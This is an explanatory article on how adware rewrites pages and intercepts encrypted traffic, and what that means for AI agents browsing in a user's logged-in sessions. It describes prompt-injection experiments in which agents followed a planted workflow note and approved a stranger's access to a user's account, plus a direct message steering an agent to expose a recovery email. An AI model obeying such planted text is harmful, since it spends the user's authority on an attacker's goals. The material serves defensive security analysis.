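# Adware that alters pages and intercepts traffic, and what it means for AI agents working in a user's logged-in browser

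## How browsers decide what to trust, and what an AI agent changes

Adware is software that earns money by showing or redirecting advertising. It often comes bundled with another program or preinstalled on a new computer. Much of it adds advertisements to pages, sends searches to a different search engine, or routes the browser's traffic through a program of its own. Browsers have recently begun to host AI agents, which read pages and click, type and navigate to carry out a user's task, often while logged in to the user's accounts. An agent works from whatever page the browser gives it, including anything adware has put there. How much that matters depends on what the browser checks before it shows a page.

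### One page load

When someone opens their webmail, the browser connects over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. The site sends back a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. To check it, the browser relies on certificate authorities, the organisations that sign certificates, and follows the chain of signatures up to a root certificate. The computer has a list of root certificates that it trusts to verify other certificates. This list typically comes with the operating system or the browser, as Ruoti, O'Neill and colleagues explain in *User Attitudes Toward the Inspection of Encrypted Traffic* (2016). If the chain ends at a root on that list and the site's name matches the one in the certificate, the browser sets up an encrypted connection.

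The site then sends its HTML, the text that describes the page. The browser uses the HTML to build the DOM, its internal, changeable model of the page. Scripts that came with the page can edit the DOM for as long as the page is open, which is how a new message appears in an inbox without a reload. The browser draws what the user sees from the current DOM, so it may differ a good deal from the HTML the site sent.

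When the user logs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests to that site. Cookies and other stored browser state make up an authenticated session, and the site treats requests that carry them as coming from the logged-in user, who doesn't have to type the password again. The site usually can't directly tell whether a person, a script or an AI system caused a given request.

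HTTPS protects data between two endpoints, so someone on the same café network cannot read or alter a user's mail on the way. It does not protect against changes made on the user's own machine. Software inside the browser can rewrite the page's DOM after decryption, and the browser will still treat the connection as secure.

Adware can also move the endpoint of the encrypted connection to a local proxy, a program on the user's machine that the browser's traffic passes through. If the proxy's maker gets a root certificate onto the computer's trusted list, the proxy can create a substitute certificate for any site the user visits, decrypt the traffic, read or change it, and send it on over a second encrypted connection. As Ruoti and colleagues point out, the browser still shows its lock icon, because it trusts the substitute certificate. Some Lenovo laptops came with Superfish, a program of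 this kind that inserted advertisements into encrypted pages.

### Extensions and the rules that keep sites apart

A browser extension is an add-on that runs with permissions the user or an administrator has granted. Ad blockers and translation tools, for example, need to read and alter pages to work. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a hierarchy of privilege in which extensions rank above web pages. Browsers are therefore designed to let extensions change pages, but not to let them control other extensions or the browser's core components.

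Browsers therefore ordinarily allow pages to be altered on the user's machine, and at least one browser maker now offers this as a feature. Microsoft's Remix, released for Edge for Business in November 2026, lets users describe in plain language how they want a page to look. Edge stores the result locally and applies it on later visits, according to 凤凰网's *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch.

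Some software skips the extension system and loads its own code into the running browser, where traffic is already decrypted. This is called browser process injection. Extensions, local proxies, and process injection are the three footholds, or positions from which interfering software can work, and each gives the software different access.

Two older rules limit what web pages can do to one another. The same-origin policy stops scripts from one origin (the protocol, host name and port in a page's address) from reading pages from another. A script on a recipe site cannot read the webmail open in the next tab, even though the browser holds the cookies for both. A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a narrower, optional header that lists which scripts and frames a site's page may load. If an attacker plants a script reference in a comment section, a strict policy stops the browser from running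 the script.

Browser engineers designed both rules to defend against hostile web pages. The browser enforces them, but an extension or a local proxy may be positioned to bypass them.

### How adware gets onto a computer

The classic way adware reaches a computer is bundling, in which the installer for a free program also installs several others. These extras are called potentially unwanted programs. *Towards Understanding Privacy Implications of Adware and Potentially Unwanted Programs*, by Urban, Tatang and colleagues, describes pay-per-install services that earn money for each computer on which their bundle is installed. It cites an earlier study that put the price of access at between 10 cents and $1.50 per installation, and another that found such programs on about 54% of 3.9 million computers, based on their antivirus data. Both figures are years old and shouldn't be read as current,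 but they show how ordinary this software has been.

When adware is preinstalled, as on the Lenovo laptops, the user doesn't have to download anything. Unit 42 reports that attackers have also placed a growing number of malicious extensions in web stores in recent years, and that stores often remove them quickly, but not always before many people have installed them. It has also seen legitimate extensions hijacked or sold, after which the new owners pushed a malicious version to everyone who had reasonably chosen to install the original.

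Tighter store rules have blocked some of the ways adware gets into browsers. Urban and colleagues ran more than 16,000 samples of adware and potentially unwanted programs against Firefox, and none managed to install an extension. They attribute this to Mozilla's decision to allow only extensions from its own repository. The samples still tampered with browsing sessions by other means.

Whether adware is classed as "unwanted" or "malicious" usually depends on what it tells the user and how it gets onto the machine. Under the convention that Urban and colleagues set out, adware is malicious if it injects advertisements or collects data without adequately telling the user, and if it arrives the way other malware does, for example through a download that starts automatically when someone visits a page. A bundled program with a licence screen and a checkbox can avoid being classed as malicious,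 even if few people read the screen.

The label "adware" or "potentially unwanted program" is a poor guide to what the software can do. In the same study, more than 45% of the samples sent out personal data or tracked the user. Roughly 27% of the adware and 30% of the potentially unwanted programs, the milder-sounding category, collected the full address of every page visited. The risk to an agent working in the same browser depends on the access the software has gained there, whatever its legal standing.

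### What the agent does

A browser agent works in a loop, as *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes. The user states a task once, at the start. At each step, the surrounding software converts the current page into a form the model can take in, the model returns one or more actions (go to an address, click, type, finish), and the software carries them out in the browser. The cycle then repeats with the resulting page. A long task takes many turns of the loop. For example, *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Jacob Bank, a vice-president of product at Google, recently had Chrome's agent fill in a school-lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter.

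The conversion step determines which alterations reach the model. Some agents get text from the DOM, some get a screenshot, and some get both. The text can contain material that a person wouldn't see on the screen, such as words hidden by the page's styling. A screenshot leaves out hidden text but includes any advertisement that an injected script has drawn over the page. Either way, the model works from the page after any changes by extensions and proxies, and the basic loop does not compare that page with the one the site sent.

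When an agent clicks on a page, the browser sends the user's cookies with the request, so the site treats the click as the user's. The agent can also read a page on one site and act on another in the next step. In Hossen's analysis, this makes it a channel between origins that the browser otherwise keeps apart. The same-origin policy does not stop this, because it governs scripts on a page and the agent is not one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested existing products and found that they often moved data across origins in ways the policy is meant to prevent, both in ordinary use and under attack.

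The user wants some of that movement, such as copying a flight time from an airline's site into a calendar. Staying within one origin is also not always safe. *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on controlling how information flows through browser agents, describes an attack that takes place entirely on one social network, where a direct message tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile.

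### Where the agent runs

Products of late 2026 put the agent in one of three places, and the same company often offers more than one.

An AI agent can be part of the browser. Gemini in Chrome has a feature called auto browse, which can access the same sites as the user, including those the user is signed in to, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. With permission, it can also have Google's password manager log in to other sites without Gemini receiving the password. In December 2026 Google extended auto browse from its two more expensive subscriptions to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India, McNeal reports. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork does similar work in Edge if an administrator has switched the feature on. Nopanen (2026) found in *Copilot Cowork browser use*, an early hands-on account, that it opens a hidden tab and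 works there with the user's own sign-ins, while the user follows along through chat updates. The user may therefore never look at the page the agent is reading.

An agent can also be an extension in an ordinary browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* reads the pages a user has open and clicks, types and fills in forms on sites where the user is already signed in. OpenAI's Chrome extension for its Codex agent uses the existing Chrome profile, with its sessions, open tabs and other extensions.

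An agent can also use a separate browser. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app contains a browser that keeps its own cookies and history, and ChatGPT can also use a cloud browser. Anthropic added a built-in browser to its desktop app in August 2026. It shares nothing from the user's own browser unless the user chooses, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*. New users now get the built-in browser by default, while people who already had the Chrome extension stay with the extension.

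Standalone AI browsers, which looked like the future in 2025, have since struggled. OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 and later set 9 August 2026 as its shutdown date, moving its agent features into the ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* reported in July 2026 that Perplexity's rival browser, Comet, was losing momentum and that another, Dia, was turning to business customers.

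An agent's exposure to adware depends heavily on where its browser runs. An extension that rewrites pages in the user's Chrome also rewrites them for any agent working in that Chrome, whether Google built the agent in or the user added it. A separate browser on the same computer doesn't load Chrome's extensions, though OpenAI's browser supports extensions of its own. A local proxy may still intercept the separate browser's traffic, depending on whether that browser follows the operating system's proxy settings and trusts the same root certificates. A remote browser loads its pages on another machine, where software on the user's computer can't reach them.

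The drawback of a remote browser is that it lacks the user's existing logins. Google's Gemini Spark, an agent that can use either a local or a remote browser, has to stop in the remote one and wait for the user whenever a site asks for a sign-in. Google notes that if the user closes the laptop partway through a task, Spark may continue in a remote browser what it began in the local one.

### Prompt injection, and the question for adware

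Prompt injection occurs when an AI follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's content together, in much the same form, and has to infer which instructions to follow. Google warns its users that websites, emails and documents may contain such text, which the agent can read even though they can't see it.

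An injected instruction need not look like an attack. In Hossen's experiments, the user asked the agent only to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. Someone else had added a two-sentence note to the page, worded like routine office workflow, saying that an access review was holding things up. The agent followed the link and approved a third party's request for access to the user's account. In a second scenario, it registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. Across both scenarios and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs and in none of the 92 runs with a harmless note instead. The test service was Hossen's own and required no second confirmation, so a real service might stop some of these attempts.

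Hossen calls an agent in this position a confused deputy, an old term for a program that holds authority from one party and lets another choose what to use it on. The original example was a compiler with permission to write to a billing file. When a caller named that file as the destination for the compiler's output, the compiler overwrote it.

An altered page can also mislead an agent even if the page contains no instructions. If adware swaps the link behind a download button or replaces a real result with a sponsored one, an agent faithfully doing its task may end up in the wrong place, just as a person would.

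The attacker in Hossen's study could write text on one web page but had no control over the browser. Hossen sets aside the stronger attacker because someone who controls the browser "would need no injection". This is a serious objection to worrying about adware and agents together, since software that can already read the user's mail has little need to trick an assistant into reading it. But some adware may have less access than that. An extension may have permission to alter only a handful of sites, while the agent beside it can open any site the user can and may be able to draw on connected documents and saved logins. Assessing an agent in a browser that adware has altered therefore means finding out both whether the agent inherits the exposure a person would have on the same pages and whether it adds to that exposure by giving the adware access it did not have before.

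## How extensions and injected scripts change pages

An extension requests its permissions in its manifest, a file that lists the sites and browser functions it needs to access. A translation tool has a good reason to request access to every site, but a program that makes money by putting advertisements on those sites also needs that access, and the permission looks much the same in both cases.

### From permission to altered page

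Researchers have measured ad injection better than any other kind of page alteration. *Ad Injection at Scale* (Thomas, Bursztein and colleagues, 2015) examined tens of thousands of programs that insert or replace advertisements in pages. Every ad-injecting extension in the collection requested permission to modify every page the user visited.

Usually, when the user opens a page, the browser loads the extension's content script, which is JavaScript that an extension can run inside pages. The content script adds a second script, the injection library, to the DOM, and the browser fetches it from an advertising company's server. The most common library in 2014, from Superfish, sent the company the page's title and full address, along with the user's language and country. It got back a list of images, prices and links, and added them to the page. On Google, they appeared as a row of product pictures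 above the search results.

Other injectors replaced existing advertisements, highlighted words in the text or added fake search results. In one example, banners and fake results from a single extension pushed all of the page's own content off the screen. The address bar still shows the site's real name because the browser did load the site's page. Nothing shows that the additions came from elsewhere, so users may well blame the site for them.

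The browser treats an injected library as the site's own script, so the same-origin policy doesn't stop it from reading what the page shows and tracking what the user does there. One library, Visadd, reported every link the user clicked. A strict Content Security Policy (CSP) may stop the browser from fetching a library. Thomas and colleagues noted that this gives ad injectors a reason to remove the CSP before the browser can apply it, and several extensions from 2025 and 2026 do so.

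### Who gets paid

Ad injectors make money through a chain of companies. Affiliates get the software onto computers by marketing it, bundling it with popular downloads or spreading it as malware. Each affiliate builds an injection library into its software, and adding Superfish's library took a single line of code. The library's maker gets ads from ad networks and shopping programs, and gives the affiliate a share of its earnings. Retailers pay for the clicks or sales. In *New Research*, Google's summary of the study, Thomas (2015) reported about 1,000 affiliates, 25 library companies and more than 3,000 advertisers. Superfish took in about $35 million in 2013.

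Affiliates have an incentive to include several libraries, since each one earns money on pages that the others don't change. Half of the affected browsers loaded at least two libraries per page, and 30% loaded at least four.

To trace the money behind injected advertisements, Thomas and colleagues ran 398 extensions in an isolated browser. They visited 300 search and product pages on Google, Amazon and Walmart, clicked on the injected advertisements, and recorded every redirect until they reached a retailer. In one of the 114,999 chains they collected, a Google search for "Android" led Superfish to insert a $39.99 offer from Best Buy. Best Buy paid for the resulting visit, which passed through several intermediaries before reaching its site. The injection libraries then added more advertisements to Best Buy's own page.

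Retailers such as Sears, Walmart and Target could generally see only the last company in the chain, so they didn't know they were paying for injected advertisements. But the intermediaries next to the injector often gave each injection library its own tracking code, sometimes with the library's name in it, which suggests that they knew where the traffic came from. Three shopping programs (DealTime, PriceGrabber and BizRate) appeared in 58% of the chains. Google's summary gives their share as 77%, but in the paper that figure is the share of injected advertisements that came from the three largest injectors. The sample leans towards shopping because the researchers chose pages where they expected shopping advertisements.

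Affiliate rewriting makes money without changing what the user sees. Many shops pay a commission to whoever referred a customer, and they identify the referrer by a code in the link or by a cookie. An extension can replace that code with its own, so the commission goes to the extension's maker. Jollywallet, the second most common library in 2014, worked this way.

Some extensions get the same result by sending the browser to the shop through their own link. *Another cluster of potentially malicious Chrome extensions* (2023) describes such code and points out that it could just as easily send a banking session to a phishing site. The damage depends on where the operator points the redirect, and the operator can change that later.

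Google tightened its rules on affiliate links in March 2025. According to heise online's *New rules*, it was responding to allegations that Honey, PayPal's coupon extension, had swapped affiliate links to take commissions. Android Authority's *Google's trying to avoid another Honey browser extension scandal* (2025) describes the complaint as Honey trying to claim every sale, even when it had saved the user nothing. Soares (2025) announced the new policy in *Chrome Web Store policy updates*. An extension may now add or replace affiliate links only if it discloses the programme and gives the user a direct benefit, such as a discount or cashback. The policy text, Google's *Affiliate Ads*, also requires a related action by the user before each link, code or cookie is added. So an extension can still rewrite links within the rules if it finds the user a coupon and the user clicks on it.

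The rule does little to stop operators who hide what they do. In January 2026, ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* reported on GhostPoster, a set of extensions posing as translators, ad blockers and video downloaders in the Chrome, Firefox and Edge stores. Some had been active since 2020. TechRadar's *More malicious browser extensions uncovered* reported that their main code hijacked affiliate links on large shopping sites, and that the extensions downloaded this code only about 10% of the time, which made them harder to catch.

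### How common ad injection was in 2014

Thomas and colleagues also produced the best measurement of how many people saw altered pages. From 1 June to 30 September 2014, Google added a small script to pages on some of its own sites for a random sample of desktop users of Chrome, Firefox or Internet Explorer. The script contained a list of the domains and click handlers that belonged on an unaltered page. After a set time, or when the user left the page, it checked the links, scripts and frames in the DOM against that list and reported anything that didn't match. The study covered 102,562,842 page views.

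Plenty of harmless software also changes pages, including antivirus programs and toolbars. The researchers therefore ranked the foreign scripts by how often they appeared and reviewed the top 100 by hand. They judged 65 to be injection libraries. Of these, 31 hid from Google by returning an error or not responding to requests from Google's IP addresses.

The study found ad injection in 5.2% of page views. On an average day, it affected 5.5% of visiting IP addresses. This is only a rough estimate of the share of people affected, since several users can share an address and one user can have several over time. The rate was 5.1% of page views on Windows and 3.4% on Macs. It varied more by region, from about 8% in South America, South Asia and South-East Asia to 2.6% in North America and less than 0.6% in Japan and South Korea.

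A separate part of the study looked for the software responsible. Google's systems ran more than a million browser extensions and more than 25 million Windows programs to check whether they contacted the same 65 libraries, and found 50,870 extensions and 34,407 programs that did. Google's scanners classed 38% of these extensions and 17% of these programs as malware. Among the extensions, 24% also spammed the user's social network and 11% hijacked searches. More than half of the extensions had permission to access cookies, and with them the user's logged-in sessions. This is far more access than showing an advertisement requires, though having the permission doesn't prove that they used it.

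About 86% of the 34,407 programs changed a Windows setting so that traffic passed through a proxy, and the other 14% silently installed an extension. The data did not show how many of these programs also had what they would need to alter encrypted pages, either a trusted certificate or code inside the browser.

The rate on Chrome fell twice during the study. The first drop came around mid-June, after Chrome on Windows stopped accepting extensions from outside the Chrome Web Store. That closed an important route, because only 10% of the ad-injecting extensions had ever been in the store. The second came in late July, when the store began to enforce a rule that each extension must have a single purpose. The rule bars developers from marketing an extension as a game and then having it quietly put ads into search results.

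The timing suggests that the rules worked, at least in part. But the rate on Firefox also fell steadily over those months, and the researchers knew of nothing Mozilla had done that would explain it, so some of Chrome's decline may have had other causes. A good deal of injection also remained after both changes. The researchers found 249 ad-injecting extensions still active, with 25 million users in total. The store judged 192 of these, with 14 million users, to be deceptive and disabled them. Six broke no rule, because the store allowed ad injection if the developer properly disclosed it.

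The scanner had several blind spots, and most of them would make the 5.2% an undercount:

- It ran only on Google's sites, so it missed injectors that worked only elsewhere.
- The same-origin policy stopped it from looking inside frames that came from other sites.
- It could not see click handlers that scripts had attached in one common way.
- It checked domains, not full addresses. An injected advertisement from a network that the page already used would pass, and so would a link with a changed affiliate code. It caught Jollywallet only because the library itself was visible.
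- Software that controls the browser could have blocked or falsified the report. The researchers thought this unlikely over a short experiment that did nothing to stop the injectors.

If every unreviewed foreign script were an ad injector, the total would rise by at most three percentage points. That limit doesn't cover changes the scanner couldn't see.

### What Manifest V3 prevents

Chrome's extension rules have changed a great deal since then. Google announced the current set, Manifest V3, in 2018. Its most important rule for ad injection is that an extension may run only the JavaScript in its own package, which the Chrome Web Store can review. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* explains that developers could once add scripts to pages from any address on the web, and that reviewers now reject extensions that try. The rule targets the method that most injectors used in 2014.

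A second change looks less useful against ad injection. According to Google's *Manifest V3*, the company is withdrawing the function that let extensions pause and alter network requests. Only 5% of the ad-injecting extensions in the 2014 study had asked for permission to intercept requests. The great majority used content scripts, which Manifest V3 still allows. An extension with permission for a site can still read and rewrite its pages using code from its own package.

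The ban on remote code also does not cover data, which an extension can fetch from anywhere at any time. A weather extension needs to fetch today's forecast, but data can also determine what an extension does. In 2025, DomainTools' *Hidden Threats of Dual-Function Malware Found in Chrome Extensions* described a supposed AI assistant that downloaded its rules for handling network traffic from its operator's server. The operator could send new rules to block or redirect requests, or to change the headers sent with pages, and the store would not review them.

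The ban is also partly store policy, and some extensions break it. Google's *Improving security in Manifest V3* presents the ban as a policy and lists a few special cases, such as debugging tools, in which an extension can still run code it receives as text. A developer who breaks the ban has to get past the store's reviewers, but the browser may not stop the code from running afterwards. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) found that attackers had adapted to Manifest V3 by misusing the functions and settings it still offers.

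Many extensions still have broad permissions. Gautam, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, found thousands of extensions in the Chrome Web Store with enough permission to read a password from an outgoing request. Most presumably never do, but that access makes even an honest extension valuable to someone who wants to buy it or break into its developer's account.

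### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Several recent campaigns began this way. In August 2026, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) described a group of extensions that the security company Socket had traced to one operation. Eighteen were for Chrome and one was for Edge, and the operators had made 14 of them and bought the other five from their previous owners (The Hacker News, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Found With Wallet-Stealing and Crypto-Draining Code*, 2026). Each extension was clean and did what it promised when users first got it, and a later update added the malicious code. The most popular, a tool for copying text from pages that block copying, had about 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge.

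According to CyberInsider, the updated extensions removed the CSP headers from websites, then put their own scripts into the pages. The scripts came in encrypted form from the operators' servers, although Manifest V3 forbids remotely hosted code. One extension had received 16 of these scripts. Some took cookies and login tokens from cryptocurrency exchanges where the user was signed in, and one recorded what people typed into password, email and text fields on any site. Others showed fake pages that asked for the recovery phrase to a cryptocurrency wallet, or fake browser updates that told users to run commands on their computers.

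Removing a site's CSP also helps unrelated attackers who have planted scripts there, so the user is less safe on that site even if the extension does nothing else.

Extensions removed websites' security headers in several other cases. QuickLens, one of the five bought extensions, had already drawn attention in February 2026. Heal Security reports that an update to QuickLens's 7,000 users asked for new permissions through an ordinary prompt, of a kind most people accept, and then removed the main security headers from every site they visited. A year earlier, according to Cyber Security News, the software company GitLab had found screen-capture tools and ad blockers that removed CSP headers from the first 2,000 websites a user visited in each session. Notebookcheck traces that campaign to compromised developer accounts and to developers who had unknowingly handed over control. *Beware EviLLM*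 (2026) reports that the campaign reached at least 3.2 million users. It also cites a separate breach at the security company Cyberhaven that affected extensions with 2.6 million users.

Some extensions still combine advertising with theft, as they did in 2014. In April 2026 Socket reported 108 Chrome extensions that shared one control system. According to daily.dev's summary of the findings, they placed gambling advertisements over YouTube and TikTok and removed security headers, and some copied the user's Telegram session every 15 seconds. HotHardware's *Security Warning Issued As 100+ Chrome Extensions Get Caught Stealing Data* says that the extensions were malicious from the start and had only about 20,000 installations in total. A user who noticed the gambling advertisements might reasonably have thought the extension was only a nuisance.

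Other extensions make changes that are much harder to notice. Underhill (2026), in *Silent Swap Uses Fake Chrome Extension to Steal Crypto*, describes one that replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses so that payments went to the thief. The technique is close to affiliate rewriting, which also changes a string of characters so that someone else gets the money. But a rewritten affiliate link usually costs the user nothing, while a replaced wallet address costs them the whole payment.

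Session theft may not need any visible change to the page. Arete reports five extensions from January 2026 that posed as tools for workplace platforms such as Workday and NetSuite and let attackers take over accounts there. In September, Boychenko's *Malicious Chrome and Firefox Extensions Steal Crypto Traders’ Session and Wallet Data* described four extensions that waited until the user had logged in to one of two trading platforms, then copied the session and wallet data. They ran inside pages where the user was already signed in and exploited no flaw in the platforms. Their code targeted only those two platforms, but an agent in the same browser may also be able to open the user's email.

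### Whether the 2014 rate still holds

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2014 measurement, so the current share of altered page views is unknown. Classic ad injection is probably rarer on Chrome now, because the store has closed the outside route that supplied most of the extensions and bans deceptive ones, and Manifest V3 forbids the remote libraries. These changes don't show how far the rate has fallen or whether other kinds of alteration have grown.

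Recent reports count users or installations, not people whose pages were altered. ModHeader, a tool for editing web headers, had roughly 900,000 users on Chrome and perhaps 700,000 more on Edge when Google and Microsoft removed it in July 2026, according to The Hacker News. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* attributes the removal to hidden code for collecting browsing history, which is serious but doesn't alter pages. GhostPoster had 840,000 installations, but its main code may never have run on many of them. Adding these figures together would count some people twice and leave out any campaigns that researchers haven't found.

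Extensions can also stay in users' browsers after a store removes them. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) warns that people who installed any of the 19 extensions from August may still have them unless they checked and removed them by hand. It also suggests that Google's hopes for Manifest V3 may be "wishful thinking". That seems too harsh, because the known cases are the ones that got past the rules, and there is no count of those the rules stopped. Thomas and colleagues designed their scanner so that any website could reuse it, and a large site could run it again today.

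## How adware reads and changes encrypted traffic

An extension needs permission from the browser and appears in the browser's list of extensions. An installed program can avoid needing that permission and appearing in that list by altering traffic before it reaches the browser or by running inside the browser's own process. Either way, it can change encrypted pages as well as unencrypted ones.

### Interception by a local proxy

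HTTPS gets its encryption from a protocol called TLS, which should stop anyone from sitting between the browser and a site. Adware gets round this by changing which certificates the computer trusts:

1. During installation, the program adds its own root certificate to the computer's trusted list. It has the matching private key, so it can now sign certificates for any site.
2. It routes the browser's traffic through itself, either by changing the proxy settings or by installing a network driver that catches traffic from every program.
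3. When the user opens, say, their bank's site, the proxy makes and signs a substitute certificate with the bank's name on it, and the browser accepts it.
4. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, to the real bank. It decrypts, reads or edits, and re-encrypts whatever passes between the two.

The login looks ordinary to the bank, but the browser receives a page that the proxy has already changed. The proxy can also alter the page's headers, including any Content Security Policy (CSP), before the browser applies them. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*, one such proxy could read login details, Social Security numbers, medical information and email.

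The padlock still means that the connection is encrypted, but only as far as the proxy, which is on the user's own computer. It gives no information about the connection from the proxy to the bank. The browser never receives the bank's real certificate, so the user depends on the proxy to check it, and several well-known proxies didn't do so properly.

Someone who opens the certificate's details can see who signed it, but some proxies fake the signer's name. *TLS Proxies* (O'Neill, Ruoti and colleagues, 2014) reports 49 substitute certificates that falsely named DigiCert, the authority that issued the site's real one. Certificate pinning, which ties a site to particular keys, doesn't help either, because browsers skip that check for locally installed roots (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, 2017).

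### Code inside the browser

In browser process injection, adware attaches its code to the browser's traffic-handling functions, so it can edit each page after the browser decrypts it and before the browser displays it. The encrypted connection still runs from the browser to the site, so a user who checks the certificate finds the right one.

Criminals had already used this method in Zeus, a program for stealing banking details. The method was new to adware when a program called Wajam adopted it, according to de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan's *Privacy and Security Risks of "Not-a-Virus" Bundled Adware* (2019).

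The method takes more upkeep than a proxy because the injected code has to find the right functions, and their position changes between browser versions. Wajam's list covered 47 versions of Chrome in November 2014 and 1,176 in July 2018, along with several less common browsers built on the same code. The method doesn't work on a browser that isn't on the list, so it might not affect a separate browser for an AI agent until that browser had enough users to be worth adding.

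Browser makers have tried to keep foreign code out. Chrome blocked Wajam's component by name in November 2014 because it could cause crashes, but the block stopped working within about a month. WeLiveSecurity, ESET's security research site, later reported that Chrome and Firefox had begun to block injected code in general, and that this version of Wajam no longer worked in up-to-date copies of either. But De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan found it still fully working in the latest Chrome, Firefox and Internet Explorer on a 32-bit Windows 7 machine. The two accounts may describe different releases. Wajam's operators were still updating their list of browser versions in July 2018, which suggests that the method was still making them money.

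### Wajam

Wajam began in Montreal as a search tool that added social media posts by the user's friends to results from Google and other sites. It made money from advertisements. According to WeLiveSecurity, the company quietly removed the connections to Facebook, LinkedIn and Google+ between 2012 and 2014, although the product's main function depended on them. By then, users were complaining about the number of advertisements and how hard the program was to uninstall. It spread through more than 50 pay-per-install services.

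Canada's privacy commissioner investigated the company in 2016 and 2017. The company reported "hundreds of millions of installations" and about 400 terabytes of personal information. The commissioner listed 14 corrective measures. The company sold the business to a new firm in Hong Kong instead of carrying them out, and declared that Canadian rules no longer applied to it. The software kept working under other names.

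De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan collected 52 samples of Wajam from 2013 to 2018. They installed each one on a fresh virtual machine, recorded its network traffic and the changes it made, and took selected samples apart to see how they worked. They found four generations, which overlap in time:

| Dates of samples | Samples | Method | Certificate the browser receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2013 to July 2014 | 4 | Browser add-on | The site's own |
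| September 2014 to January 2016 | 6 | Local proxy, through the browser's proxy settings | Substitute |
| October 2014 to March 2017 | 19 | Browser process injection | The site's own |
| January 2016 to July 2018 | 23 | System-wide interception by a network driver | Substitute |

WeLiveSecurity attributes these changes largely to new protections in browsers and operating systems. If so, Wajam's operators responded to tighter extension rules by moving to methods that have more access and that extension stores don't control. A macOS version began as a Safari plugin in 2017 and had become a local proxy by mid-2018.

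The network driver has the widest reach because it intercepts encrypted traffic from every program on the computer except those on an exclusion list, such as Dropbox and Skype. A separate browser for an agent would be exposed unless it was on that list or rejected the substitute certificates.

#### What it did to pages

Wajam downloaded a list of websites, and the script to add to each, about once an hour. The list had about 100 patterns covering sites including Google, Facebook, YouTube, eBay and TripAdvisor. One pattern matched every blog hosted on WordPress.com, which could mean several million sites.

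On Google, the script sometimes put Wajam's own results at the top, styled like the rest of the page. In other cases it changed the first few links so that a click opened the expected page in a new tab, while the old tab passed the user's search terms to a series of advertising trackers and ended up on an unrelated page. The script could also send the user to Yahoo's results for the same search, and some users may not have noticed the difference.

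Wajam removed the CSP from pages on Facebook, Yandex, mail.ru, Yahoo Search and the Indian shopping site Flipkart before the pages reached the browser, so that its script would load. It sometimes removed other security headers, including one that stops other sites from displaying the page inside a frame. As with the extensions that remove headers, this also weakens the user's protection against unrelated attackers.

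#### What it leaked

From about September 2015, Wajam's installer sent the user's browsing history from Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome (and, in later versions, Opera) to the company's servers. It also sent the addresses of downloaded files and a list of the programs on the computer.

Only the newest sample, from July 2018, encrypted the browsing history when sending it. With earlier samples, anyone who could watch the user's network traffic could read the history. Chrome deletes history after three months, but the other browsers could hold several years. HTTPS normally hides the full addresses of visited pages from others on the network, but Wajam's earlier installers exposed months or years of them at once.

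#### How it let outsiders in

The driver version of Wajam did not check that a certificate belonged to the site that presented it. In a test, the researchers posed as Google with a certificate for a different domain. Wajam accepted it and gave Internet Explorer a substitute certificate that the browser trusted. Chrome had a further check that would have blocked this attack.

All samples of the driver version also shared one private key, but to exploit it an attacker would have had to guess the root certificate's name, which was different on each computer. The researchers judged that generally impractical, although they also found certificates with much shorter names, which may indicate weaker versions.

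Wajam's updates were a more serious problem because it fetched its list of sites and scripts over an unencrypted connection and protected the files with a key that was the same in every copy. Anyone who could alter the user's network traffic could therefore replace the list with their own. The researchers built a proof of concept that added their script to a bank's login page, where it could read the username and password as the user typed them. Each list also included the address of the next one, so an attacker who succeeded once could keep control after the user left that network.

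A similar flaw in program updates, fixed in February 2018, would have let an attacker install software with full control of the computer, though the researchers didn't test this flaw.

Because of these flaws, more people could mislead an agent. The attacker in Hossen's experiments had to be able to write text on a page the agent would read. On a computer with Wajam, a stranger on a café's network might be able to put text on almost any page, including pages where the real site lets no one else write. Wajam's operators didn't need these flaws, since they could change any page by sending out a new list.

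#### How far it spread

Antivirus tools often missed new Wajam samples. On average, about nine of some 69 scanners flagged a sample in its first hour, and about 37 did after two weeks.

The number of people affected is uncertain. The company's figure of hundreds of millions counts installations over several years. De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan combined the traffic rankings of Wajam's 332 known domains and estimated that, as a single domain, it would have ranked as high as 5,246th in the world. They also opened connections through volunteers' home computers and looked for Wajam's certificates. They found 214 cases among 911,000 computers in 33 countries in June 2017, and 52 among 4.2 million worldwide in March 2019. These low rates don't establish how many people were affected, because the volunteers weren't a representative sample and the test couldn't detect the version that works inside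 the browser.

The researchers also found OtherSearch, which used the same interception toolkit and default key as Wajam but lacked the varying names that partly protected Wajam's users. Its installer exposed the login details for an online database of more than 100 million Google searches. The researchers reported the database to the hosting company and the French authorities.

### Superfish on Lenovo laptops

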